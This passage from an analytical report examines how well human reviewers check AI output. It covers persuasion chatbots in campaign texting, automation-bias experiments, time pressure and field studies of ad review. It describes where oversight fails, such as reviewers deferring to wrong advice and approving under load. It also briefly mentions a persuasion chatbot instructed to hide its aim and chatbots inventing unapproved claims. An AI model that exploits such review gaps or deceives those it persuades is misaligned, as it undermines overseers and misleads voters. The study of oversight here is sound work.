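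These experiments probably exaggerate the conflict. The participants were paid volunteers, and in the 2026 political experiments they talked for a median of 14 minutes, whereas voters get a text while they are doing something else. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore consider whether people receive a message as well as whether they accept it. Only about one in a hundred voters who got texts about the Wisconsin court election wrote back. Someone who asks a single question and leaves won't see 37 claims. Speed then gives an unreviewed chatbot less of an advantage, and review also takes less work, because a short answer may contain only a claim or two. The conflict is probably mild in ordinary campaign texting and sharper wherever a chatbot gets people to talk at length.

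The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 points. This matters little to a campaign that texts voters in the last week before an election, but one that starts half a year earlier would lose very little by reviewing its messages.

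Real voters may also be warier than volunteers, although knowing that a campaign is behind the chatbot does not seem to be enough to make people wary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all their participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The shift dropped to 6.3 points only among those who also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide that it was doing so.

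A more serious objection to the inference is that a campaign could approve its facts in advance. At two minutes each, staff could check 200 claims in under seven hours, and the chatbot could then use them in any number of conversations. It would keep its speed and most of its volume, so persuasion and review would hardly conflict as long as the chatbot actually stuck to the approved claims.

Prepared text might help human persuaders as well. Debaters in the 2026 experiments could not copy and paste, so they had to compose every reply while their partner waited, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed them. A volunteer with a good set of approved passages might close part of the gap with the AI. How the text appears may also matter. On the French site, the same stored answers won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched them being written out, but only 29% when they appeared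 all at once. A campaign can reveal approved text gradually in a chat window on its website, but text messages arrive whole.

Keeping a language model to the list is the hard part. It can combine two approved facts into a claim that nobody approved, for example by saying that a policy caused a fall in crime that merely came after it. Voters will also ask about things the list doesn't cover. A campaign could avoid both problems by letting the chatbot send only fixed passages, but it would probably lose some persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, although part of that difference may be because the conversations contained more text. Alternatively, software could compare each reply with the list and hold any reply with a new claim until a person has read it. That would make live review practical again, but the reviewers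 would never see the new claims that the software missed.

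## Experiments on automation bias: how often people accept wrong machine advice

A campaign that keeps its review step needs reviewers who will overrule the software when it is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people do this by giving them machine advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

### Two ways to measure it

The share of wrong advice that people accept overstates automation bias, because some people would have made the same mistake without advice. Researchers can account for this by running a comparison group without advice, or by asking each person for an answer before and after the advice appears. With the second method, they can count negative consultations, cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment.

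Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, tested 26 British GPs on 20 patient cases each. For each case, the GP chose a prescription, saw advice from a simulated computer system and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong in 156 of the 520 cases.

| First answer | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 |
| Right | Wrong | 27 |
| Wrong | Right | 68 |
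| Wrong | Wrong | 190 |

The rate of negative consultations depends on which cases are counted, since the 27 make up 5.2% of all cases but 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Even the higher figure understates how often wrong advice led GPs to abandon a correct answer, because it includes cases in which their first answer was already wrong. If their first answers were right about as often in those 156 cases as they were overall, roughly 79 were correct, and the GPs abandoned about a third of them.

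When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an editor guesses that 2,000 people attended a rally, the software suggests 5,000, and the editor settles on 3,200. The weight of advice is 1,200 / 3,000, or 0.4, because the editor moved 40% of the way to the software's figure. A value of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The measure doesn't show whether the editor was right to move, and an average of 0.5 could mean that everybody compromised or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it. It also can't be used when a reviewer can only send a message or stop it, so the experiments closest to review mostly count errors.

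### From cockpits to clinics

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment, which compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Those without the computer did better than those whose computer was very reliable but imperfect.

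Skitka also reported to NASA on a comparison of identical events with and without an aid. The aid caused omission errors but modestly improved performance on everything else, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Professional pilots also made such errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Goddard gives an omission rate of 55% for an aviation study that Mosier's group published in 1997.

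The two figures that writers on automation bias quote most often come from medicine, and both go back to a systematic review that Goddard carried out before testing the GPs. The first is that negative consultations occur in 6 to 11% of cases, the range across four studies. These are percentages of all cases, including those where the advice was right. Few clinical studies stated how often the advice was wrong, so we can't work out from this range how likely wrong advice is to mislead someone. The same studies also found benefits. In the one with 6% negative consultations, the software corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases, and in another, with 7%, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

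Goddard also pooled four other studies, each with a comparison group that got no computer advice, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11 to 44%). In three of the studies people interpreted heart traces, and in the fourth nurses looked for errors in drug orders. People given wrong advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people given no advice. The difference is 12 percentage points, so most of the people who made a wrong decision after wrong advice would probably have made one anyway.

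Later experiments found much larger effects. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine prescribing tasks, each containing one drug that was dangerous for the patient. The students caught the dangerous drug 51% of the time without software checks and 92% of the time with correct alerts. In the remaining tasks, the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The students then caught the dangerous drug 22% of the time, and they left out the safe drug in 64% of these tasks, compared with 7% when they had no software.

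The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had instructed them to always check alerts in the system's built-in drug reference. Neither interruptions nor longer cases made a clear difference. The false alert always appeared alongside the missed danger, so it may have distracted some students from the real problem and caused part of the drop to 22%.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

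### Checking figures that an AI extracted

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to review, in which people only judge whether the machine is right, whereas doctors and pilots mostly use machine advice to help make their own decisions. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such reports. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

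How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| What was wrong with the figure | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A misprint, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so people could have caught the last kind of error without any expertise, but they had to understand the rules rather than match numbers. A campaign's reviewers would probably also find it harder to catch a real statistic that doesn't support the claim built on it than a wrong date. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so a manager could not have found the bad decisions by looking for the quick ones.

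Beck and colleagues also varied three things at random. In one variation, half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This group flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for differences between participants. The extra typing seems to have made people hold back unless they were fairly sure. In a lot of review software, objecting also takes more work than approving, because it requires an explanation rather than one click.

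The other two variations made no clear difference. Participants who saw three correct figures at the start judged the remaining seven about as well as those who saw three wrong ones. Offering the most accurate 10% a bonus of £0.75 did not help either. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best at a task that was too hard for them.

Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, so an organisation that hires reviewers without asking about their attitudes may end up with people who are rather trusting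 of AI.

This doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. The researchers could only measure attitudes, not assign them, and the sceptics may have differed in other ways. Their advantage also depends on how many items are wrong. Readiness to object helps when four figures in seven are wrong, but if one in a hundred were wrong, it would mostly stop good items.

The experiment had no group that checked the tables without a suggested figure, so it can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task. People who missed a breach of the rules may have trusted the AI or may not have understood the rules. The results for one table support the second explanation. Its suggested figure was correct, but recognizing this took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

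### Advice from language models

More recent experiments suggest that people also defer to language models. A 2026 article, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a leading model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

Researchers at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates in 1,526 résumé-screening scenarios, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The team simulated the AI recommendations, basing their levels of bias on what it had measured in real models. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people showed little bias when they had no recommendations, and followed the AI's picks about 90% of the time when its bias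 was severe.

A reviewer would find this kind of error especially hard to catch. Anyone who reads the table carefully can see a wrong emissions figure, but a biased recommendation to interview one candidate rather than another may look reasonable on its own. The bias appears only when somebody compares many recommendations, so checking each item carefully, as most review steps require, may do little against it.

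### When following the machine is sensible

People also make the opposite error and reject good advice. Goddard's GPs got 58% of their final answers right, but would have got 70% right by always following the computer. They gave 217 wrong final answers but received only 156 pieces of wrong advice, so in at least 61 cases a GP gave a wrong final answer despite having seen the right one. That is more than twice the 27 negative consultations. A health service that responded to those 27 by telling GPs to distrust the computer could easily have made their prescribing worse.

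Romeo and Conti treat both errors as miscalibrated trust, meaning trust that doesn't match how reliable the system is. It is less clear why people err in one direction or the other. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. But in their own experiment, three wrong figures at the start had no such effect.

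"Bias" may be the wrong word for following a machine if people can lose so much by ignoring it. Suppose a newsroom tool gets 95 alerts in 100 right, and an editor working alone would get 85 right. If the editor can't tell which alerts are wrong, they will make 5 errors by always following the tool and 15 by ignoring it. An experimenter who looked only at the five wrong alerts would record a 100% rate of commission errors for an editor who always followed the tool, even though that was the better policy.

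The GPs seem to have been in roughly this position. Of the 95 answers they changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, 28% changed for the worse, about the same as the share of advice that was wrong. They showed no sign that they could tell good advice from bad, but they still gained by changing their answers. The medical students' results are similar. If their catch rates stayed the same, software that flagged the dangerous drug in more than about 41% of cases would have increased the number they caught overall, despite the harm it did when it failed.

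The early researchers partly allowed for this. Mosier and colleagues attribute the errors to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", and a heuristic, or mental shortcut, can be worth the mistakes it causes. Some later work also presents people as fairly discerning users of advice. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* models how 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. In the model, people gain from the aid while limiting the damage when it is wrong.

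The case for deferring to a machine is weaker when people can check its advice. Lyell and colleagues' students could open the drug reference from the alert itself, so they did not have to choose between trusting the alert and trusting their memory. Accepting an alert unchecked is reasonable only if the mistakes that checking would prevent don't justify the time and effort, which is hard to argue when a drug could seriously harm a patient. However, Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong advice.

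Deference is a problem for a review step whether it is a bias or a sensible shortcut. The editor who follows the tool every time makes the same five errors as the tool would alone. Trusting the tool may well be the best decision this editor can make, but the newsroom is then paying for a review that catches none of the tool's errors.

### More errors than in real work

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most reviewers would see. It was wrong in 30% of the GPs' cases, 30% of the radiologists' mammograms after the opening ones, half of the medical students' tasks with software, and four of the seven scored emissions tables. Researchers plant this many errors so that enough participants encounter them. If only 1% of the figures in the emissions experiment had been wrong, about 90% of participants would have gone through all ten tables without seeing an error.

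The published rates therefore do not carry over directly to real work. If the GPs had followed wrong advice just as readily but received it in only 1% of cases, negative consultations would have fallen from 5.2% of cases to 0.17%, or about one in 580. A campaign that applied the 6 to 11% range to its own messages would probably overestimate how often its software misleads its staff.

However, the chance of missing any given error may be higher in real work, where errors are rarer and reviewers have longer to get used to the system. Goddard's review cites several studies in which people monitored a highly reliable system less carefully than a less reliable one. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short for fatigue to show. Real reviewers might do better in other ways, because they often know the subject better than crowdworkers and may have to answer for mistakes.

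Another drawback of the before-and-after method is that it makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, whereas a volunteer approving suggested replies normally sees the software's answer first. Committing first may make people more careful, and some organisations use it as a safeguard for that reason.

The GPs' results also do not show what happens when a reviewer has to hurry. Goddard had planned to give some of the GPs only 20 to 30 seconds per decision, but had to drop the comparison because too few signed up.

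## Experiments with a clock: what time pressure adds

Other researchers have made the comparison Goddard had to drop. They limited the time for each decision to see whether people in a hurry accept more wrong advice.

Some writers treat it as settled that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" for this and uses it to test a new measure of how much programmers rely on AI. The study gives 20 people one hour to build a web application and another 20 people four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure will give the one-hour group higher scores.

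Experiments do not consistently show that time pressure increases automation bias. In some, hurried people accepted more wrong advice, in others they accepted about as much as usual, and in a few they did better because they followed the machine. These differences seem to come mostly from how reliable the machine was, whether its advice came before or after people had looked at the case themselves, how hard the advice was to check, and how tight the time limit was.

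Some of it also comes from what researchers count as reliance. People can use a machine more without accepting more of its mistakes. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) found that people planning military strikes used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but did not significantly change how they solved the problems.

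### When hurrying helps

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises the best-known early result, a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure improved the performance of people helped by a highly reliable aid. Given enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

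In the same year, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied the reliability of the aid as well as the time available to participants, who looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure again made people depend more on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could get people to use good automation they would otherwise ignore. This is a problem for a review step, because overall accuracy can rise while the catch rate (the share of bad items stopped) falls sharply. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool gets 950 of 1,000 items right. With plenty of time, a reviewer stops 30 of the 50 bad items but also 60 of the good ones, making 80 mistakes. In a hurry, the same reviewer approves everything and makes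 50 mistakes. Accuracy rises from 92% to 95%, but the catch rate falls from 60% to zero. Such a change could go unnoticed in any experiment that reports only overall accuracy.

In Tunstall and Rice's experiments, hurrying people towards the aid's answer helped less when the targets were easier to find. Someone who can spot the target at a glance has less to gain from deferring to the aid. The same is probably true of an editor who can see the profit figure in the first line of a press release.

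### Advice first, or your own look first

Review software usually shows the machine's answer from the start. Two sets of experiments suggest that this is the worse arrangement when time is short.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people screen X-ray images of luggage with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid's advice came before people inspected the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after they had inspected the image but before their final decision, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people working alone.

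Even so, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. These results are less encouraging than Rice and Keller's. The comparison of advice before and after also relies on two separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned when participants saw the AI's advice. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which turned red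 at zero but let them continue. Timed participants who answered before seeing advice then had another 20 seconds on the timer to reconsider.

| Group | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Poor advice followed, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
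| A random mix of the three | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Accuracy gives half a point for an inferior medicine, and "poor advice" covers both inferior and wrong recommendations.

The timer lowered accuracy by only 3 points among people who saw the AI's advice first, compared with 15 points among those who had no advice. By that measure, the advice protected them from the effects of hurrying. But the share of poor recommendations they resisted fell from 59% to 41%, a statistically clear drop. The share fell less, from 64% to 56%, in the group that gave its own answer first. The timer did not reduce resistance in the mixed group, where people under time pressure followed poor advice slightly less often than those without a timer.

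Swaroop and colleagues explain the effect of order through anchoring, the influence that the first piece of information has on a judgement. People start from this anchor and adjust towards a better answer, but if time runs out, they stop close to where they started. When the advice comes first, the machine's answer is the anchor, whereas people who have already reached their own answer can start from that instead.

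Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had before their first answer from the time they had to revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to revise. With little time they tended to keep their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also led them to ignore good advice. The effect of cutting the time before the first answer varied by task.

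Answering first takes longer, though. With the timer running, Swaroop's participants needed 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 when the advice came first. If a review team slowed by the same proportion, answering first would raise its workload from 80% of capacity to 107%. Answering first is also awkward for messages. An editor can look for the profit figure before seeing the suggested headline, but a volunteer who had already written a reply would have little use for the software's.

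### Pathologists with ten seconds

The experiment with the most experienced participants found no increase in automation bias under time pressure, by the usual count. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on roughly half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

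The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. Of these, 19 happened under the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases the AI's advice turned a wrong estimate into a right one.

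An even split of 38 cases is weak evidence that hurrying makes no difference. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent gives a range of possible effects, from nearly halving the rate to nearly doubling it. Some of the 38 may not be automation bias, because the first judgement was made two weeks earlier and experts do not always give the same estimate twice.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe but not more frequent. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 hurried cases and 19.4 in the unhurried ones. However, the errors varied so much from case to case that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and the researchers present it only as a description of their data.

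Their evidence that people relied more on the AI is stronger. On a version of the weight-of-advice measure that always falls between 0 and 1, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In a separate analysis, the AI's figure also counted for more in the final estimate under the countdown, and the expert's own earlier figure counted for less.

More reliance on the AI does not necessarily produce more negative consultations. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the expert's first estimate is 38% and the AI suggests 20%. Moving 48% of the way to the AI's figure gives about 29%, and moving 54% gives about 28%. Both are less accurate than the expert's first estimate, but they still count as correct because they are above 25%. A reviewer who can only send or stop a message cannot move partway, so it is hard to say how a shift of 0.06 in reliance would affect a catch rate.

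The countdown's effect on reliance was also small compared with the differences between people. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), as much as the countdown added. The AI helped on the whole. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it.

### What people leave unchecked

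Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each bag people inspected under time pressure. They greyed out each X-ray image after a fifth of a second, so that people could then see it only through a small window that they moved with the mouse. The 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, an aid first indicated whether there was a gun or knife inside.

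People given 5 seconds were worse at detecting weapons, and on bags without a weapon they uncovered less of the image before deciding. This fits a standard model of visual search, in which people check one spot after another and stop when they find the target. Finding the target already ends a search early, so a time limit mainly shortens the searches in which people find nothing. If people read messages in a similar way, hurried reviewers will save time mostly on the messages they approve, and any errors in the parts they skipped will go out.

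People did worse with the aid than without it, even though it was right 85% of the time. In every 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. It was therefore right about 96% of the time when it reported no threat, but only about 78% when it reported one. A reviewer who learned to pass every bag the aid cleared would rarely be wrong about those bags, but would miss every weapon the aid missed.

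Under the experiment's rules, a bag counted as free of weapons if time ran out before the participant answered. Review software also needs a rule for items the reviewer hasn't reached when time runs out. If it sends them anyway, the reviewer can let errors through by doing nothing.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, tested whether a machine can make up for lost time by showing its reasons. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. More transparency about the advice improved accuracy but did not cancel the effects of the shorter limit. Reasons take time to read, so they may be least useful to people who have to check advice quickly.

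Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that people detected fewer of the machine's errors when they had only 12 seconds. Because the experiment measured error detection, it is more informative about review than experiments that report only overall performance.

In their own experiment, which had the tightest time limit of all, Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide within 4 or 15 seconds whether to attack. Participants saw an AI's recommendation after reading the details of the scenario. The researchers report no effect of the time limit on how often people attacked. But the clear-cut scenarios left almost no room for one, because people attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was justified and in 2% of the cases where it was not. The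 remaining scenarios were moral dilemmas, which often had no agreed right answer against which to judge the AI's recommendation.

People did feel less responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4, and from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of the time limit as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. That seems a stretch, because people can feel slightly less responsible for a decision and still make the same one, and the published results do not separate good advice from bad.

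### How tight the limit was

How far a time limit falls short of the time people would normally take matters more than the number of seconds. Ten seconds, for example, is very little for a logic puzzle but plenty for a quick visual estimate. We can compare limits across tasks by how much they worsen the performance of people working without a machine's help. Under the countdown, the pathologists' average error without the AI grew by about an eighth. The puzzle solvers without advice took half their usual time, and their accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. It makes sense that the puzzle solvers relied much more on the machine.

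This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups also differed in expertise, task and much else. The luggage, vehicle, pathology and puzzle experiments each compared two time conditions, so they cannot show at what point people stop checking or whether a campaign's reviewers need 15 seconds or 40.

Some of the experiments, including Rosbach's with pathologists and Salatino's with officers, may also have missed an effect because they tested the same people with and without a clock. Swaroop and colleagues had this problem in their first experiment, where 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so the shifts without it were no longer a fair comparison. When the advice came first, participants followed 56% of the poor recommendations with the timer and 51% without it, too small a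 difference to rule out chance. The second experiment therefore used separate groups for the two conditions, and the effect became clear.

The habit can last beyond a single session. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) followed up Rice and Keller's experiment with 72 students and an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had learned to comply with the aid in a hurried first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. Because the aid was so accurate, they lost nothing by complying. But a volunteer who learns to review on the busiest night of a campaign may well keep the same pace on a quiet one, so extending the deadline later could change little.

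### People who follow and people who check

The averages combine people with very different results. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. The half who followed it less did better than both people without advice and the AI alone, with or without the timer. Under time pressure, the half who followed it more also did better than people without advice, but not better than the AI alone.

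This is partly true by construction, because people who reject bad recommendations will tend to score higher than the machine that makes them. So the researchers also sorted people by their behaviour in the first half of the session and measured their accuracy in the second half. The pattern held, though one result for the less reliant group became marginal. People who over-relied more in the first half also tended to do so in the second. Personality questionnaires were little use for telling the groups apart in advance. The correlations were marginal at most, but the questionnaires were very short.

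Whether advice came before or after people gave their own answer mattered mainly for those who over-relied on it. On hard puzzles under time pressure, they got 55% right when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it uses only the mixed group, so the size of the gain is uncertain. It suggests that slowing down every reviewer would waste the time of those who already check the advice.

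### From a countdown to a queue

Some of these time limits are shorter than any a newsroom or campaign reviewer faces. An editor with 25 seconds for an alert has five times as long as the hurried luggage screeners had for an image. But the screeners had only one picture to look at, and the puzzle solvers had every rule they needed in front of them. No participant had to read an unfamiliar message and check it against another source.

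None of the experiments comes near the volume of a live persuasion pipeline either. In the most recent one, Rosbach's participants judged 20 images per round. The luggage screeners saw 240 bags in the main part of their session, perhaps as many items as someone approving text messages would handle in an hour. The imagined campaign with 10,000 conversations a day would send each of its 190 reviewers more than 300 long replies daily. Poor advice was also unusually common, as in the experiments without a clock, occurring in 15% of cases in the luggage task and 40% in the puzzles.

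The participants also worked against a deadline, whereas pathologists, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, normally hurry because of the number of cases waiting. A countdown gives people little reason to finish early, but a reviewer with a queue can use any time saved on the next item, and so always has something to gain by accepting the machine's answer and moving on.

Swaroop's puzzles came closest to working through a backlog, because people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. When the advice came first, people who saw the timer took 41 seconds per puzzle, although the recommended time was 60. They didn't use the remaining time for checking, and they followed more of the poor advice. If reviewers with a backlog do the same, giving them longer for each message will not help much while hundreds of others are waiting.

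## Reviewers at work on AI-generated ads and agent actions

Outside the laboratory, reviewers mostly set their own pace and may go through hundreds of items in a row. In 2026, two companies published studies of how well people review the work of their AI products, video ads in one case and a coding agent's actions in the other. Neither company limited the time for each item, so the results are better evidence about habituation and load than about deadline pressure.

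### Sixty ads reviewed twice

Anoki turns online shops' product pages into 15-second video ads with a script, narration, captions and four or five AI-generated scenes. The scenes often get the product wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks the ads. AI models called judges look for problems with elements such as the product, script and captions. Human reviewers must accept or reject each finding and can add problems the judges missed.

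Five reviewers checked 120 ads this way. Two people then reviewed 60 of the same ads with the findings hidden. One was new to the ads, and the other had reviewed all 60 about two weeks earlier with the findings on screen.

| | First 20 ads | Middle 20 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning reviewer, findings hidden: scenes with product marked wrong | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| Returning reviewer, findings hidden: median minutes per ad | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
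| Returning reviewer, same ads with findings shown: scenes with product marked wrong | 61% | 50% | 59% |
| New reviewer, findings hidden: scenes with product marked wrong | 31% | 37% | 30% |

The returning reviewer was probably looking less carefully by the end. The last 20 ads do not seem to have been any better than the first 20. In 62% of the scenes in the last 20, most of the reviewers who saw the ads with findings had marked the product wrong, compared with 56% in the first 20. The order also cycled through the same 20 products, so each batch should have had a similar mix of products.

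However, the new reviewer sped up too, from 4.3 minutes per ad to 2.5, and marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. People get faster at a task partly because they learn how the form works, so a manager can't conclude from falling review times that the checking has got worse. The recorded times also leave out the product check, where the returning reviewer made fewer marks, because reviewers answered that question first and the software started timing only at the first answer.

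Agarwaal and colleagues found the decline in one reviewer, in an analysis they added after reading the results. Another reviewer showed no decline, so we can't say which pattern is more typical.

Habituation may not be the cause either, because this reviewer found something wrong in a quarter of the scenes and did not start with a long run of good ones. Tiredness or boredom with 60 ads the reviewer had already seen seems a better explanation.

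### Why more marks need not mean better review

Across the 60 ads, most reviewers who saw the findings marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. The two who worked without findings averaged 26%. The returning reviewer marked it wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them. The findings seem to have more than doubled the number of problems people caught.

But a mark only records that a reviewer objected. Extra marks can come from a higher catch rate, a higher false-alarm rate or both. Anoki's software adds each finding a reviewer accepts to the reviewer's answer, so someone who accepted every finding without watching the ad would produce many marks.

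Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product. The company had tested this judge on 120 other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its output. Only 26 of the 56 scenes it flagged had a defect, a precision of 46%. At first sight, this suggests that reviewers were accepting many false findings.

Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the two figures need not conflict, because a judge's flags are right more often when more scenes are defective. Their judge flagged 47% of scenes in the blind test but 70% in the review of 120 ads, so those ads probably had more defects. In the blind test, the judge flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes (90%) and 30 of the 91 good ones (33%). If those rates also held for the 120 ads, about 65% of the scenes were defective and about 84% of the judge's flags were right. Accepting only 75% of the findings would then be slightly too strict.

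On the other hand, the ads may have been no worse than the test scenes, and the judge may have raised more false alarms. If 24% of scenes were defective, as in the blind test, then at most about a third of the flagged scenes had a defect, and reviewers accepted far too much. Nobody labelled the 120 ads blind, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is closer to the truth.

The reviewers rejected the mispronunciation flags on 153 of 187 lines. They accepted 90% of the product findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logo or markings. Garbled text is easy to confirm once somebody points to it, so the reviewers seem to have checked the findings.

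The new reviewer's marks give less support to the others. Working without findings, this person marked 38% of the scenes that most reviewers with findings had marked, and about 26% of the rest. If the other reviewers' marks were mostly right, an independent person should have agreed with them more often. The two people who worked without findings also barely agreed with each other on the product, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Part of the disagreement may be because people differ over how far a generated suitcase can depart from the real one before it counts as wrong.

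Reviews with findings also took longer, with a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9. At $20 an hour, that is about $1.40 an ad instead of $1.00. This comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, and one reviewer without findings was seeing the ads for the second time. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the extra marks. In reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes, while most reviewers with findings marked 65% on the same ads. So the findings probably made the difference, either by showing people defects they had overlooked or by leading them to mark defects that weren't there.

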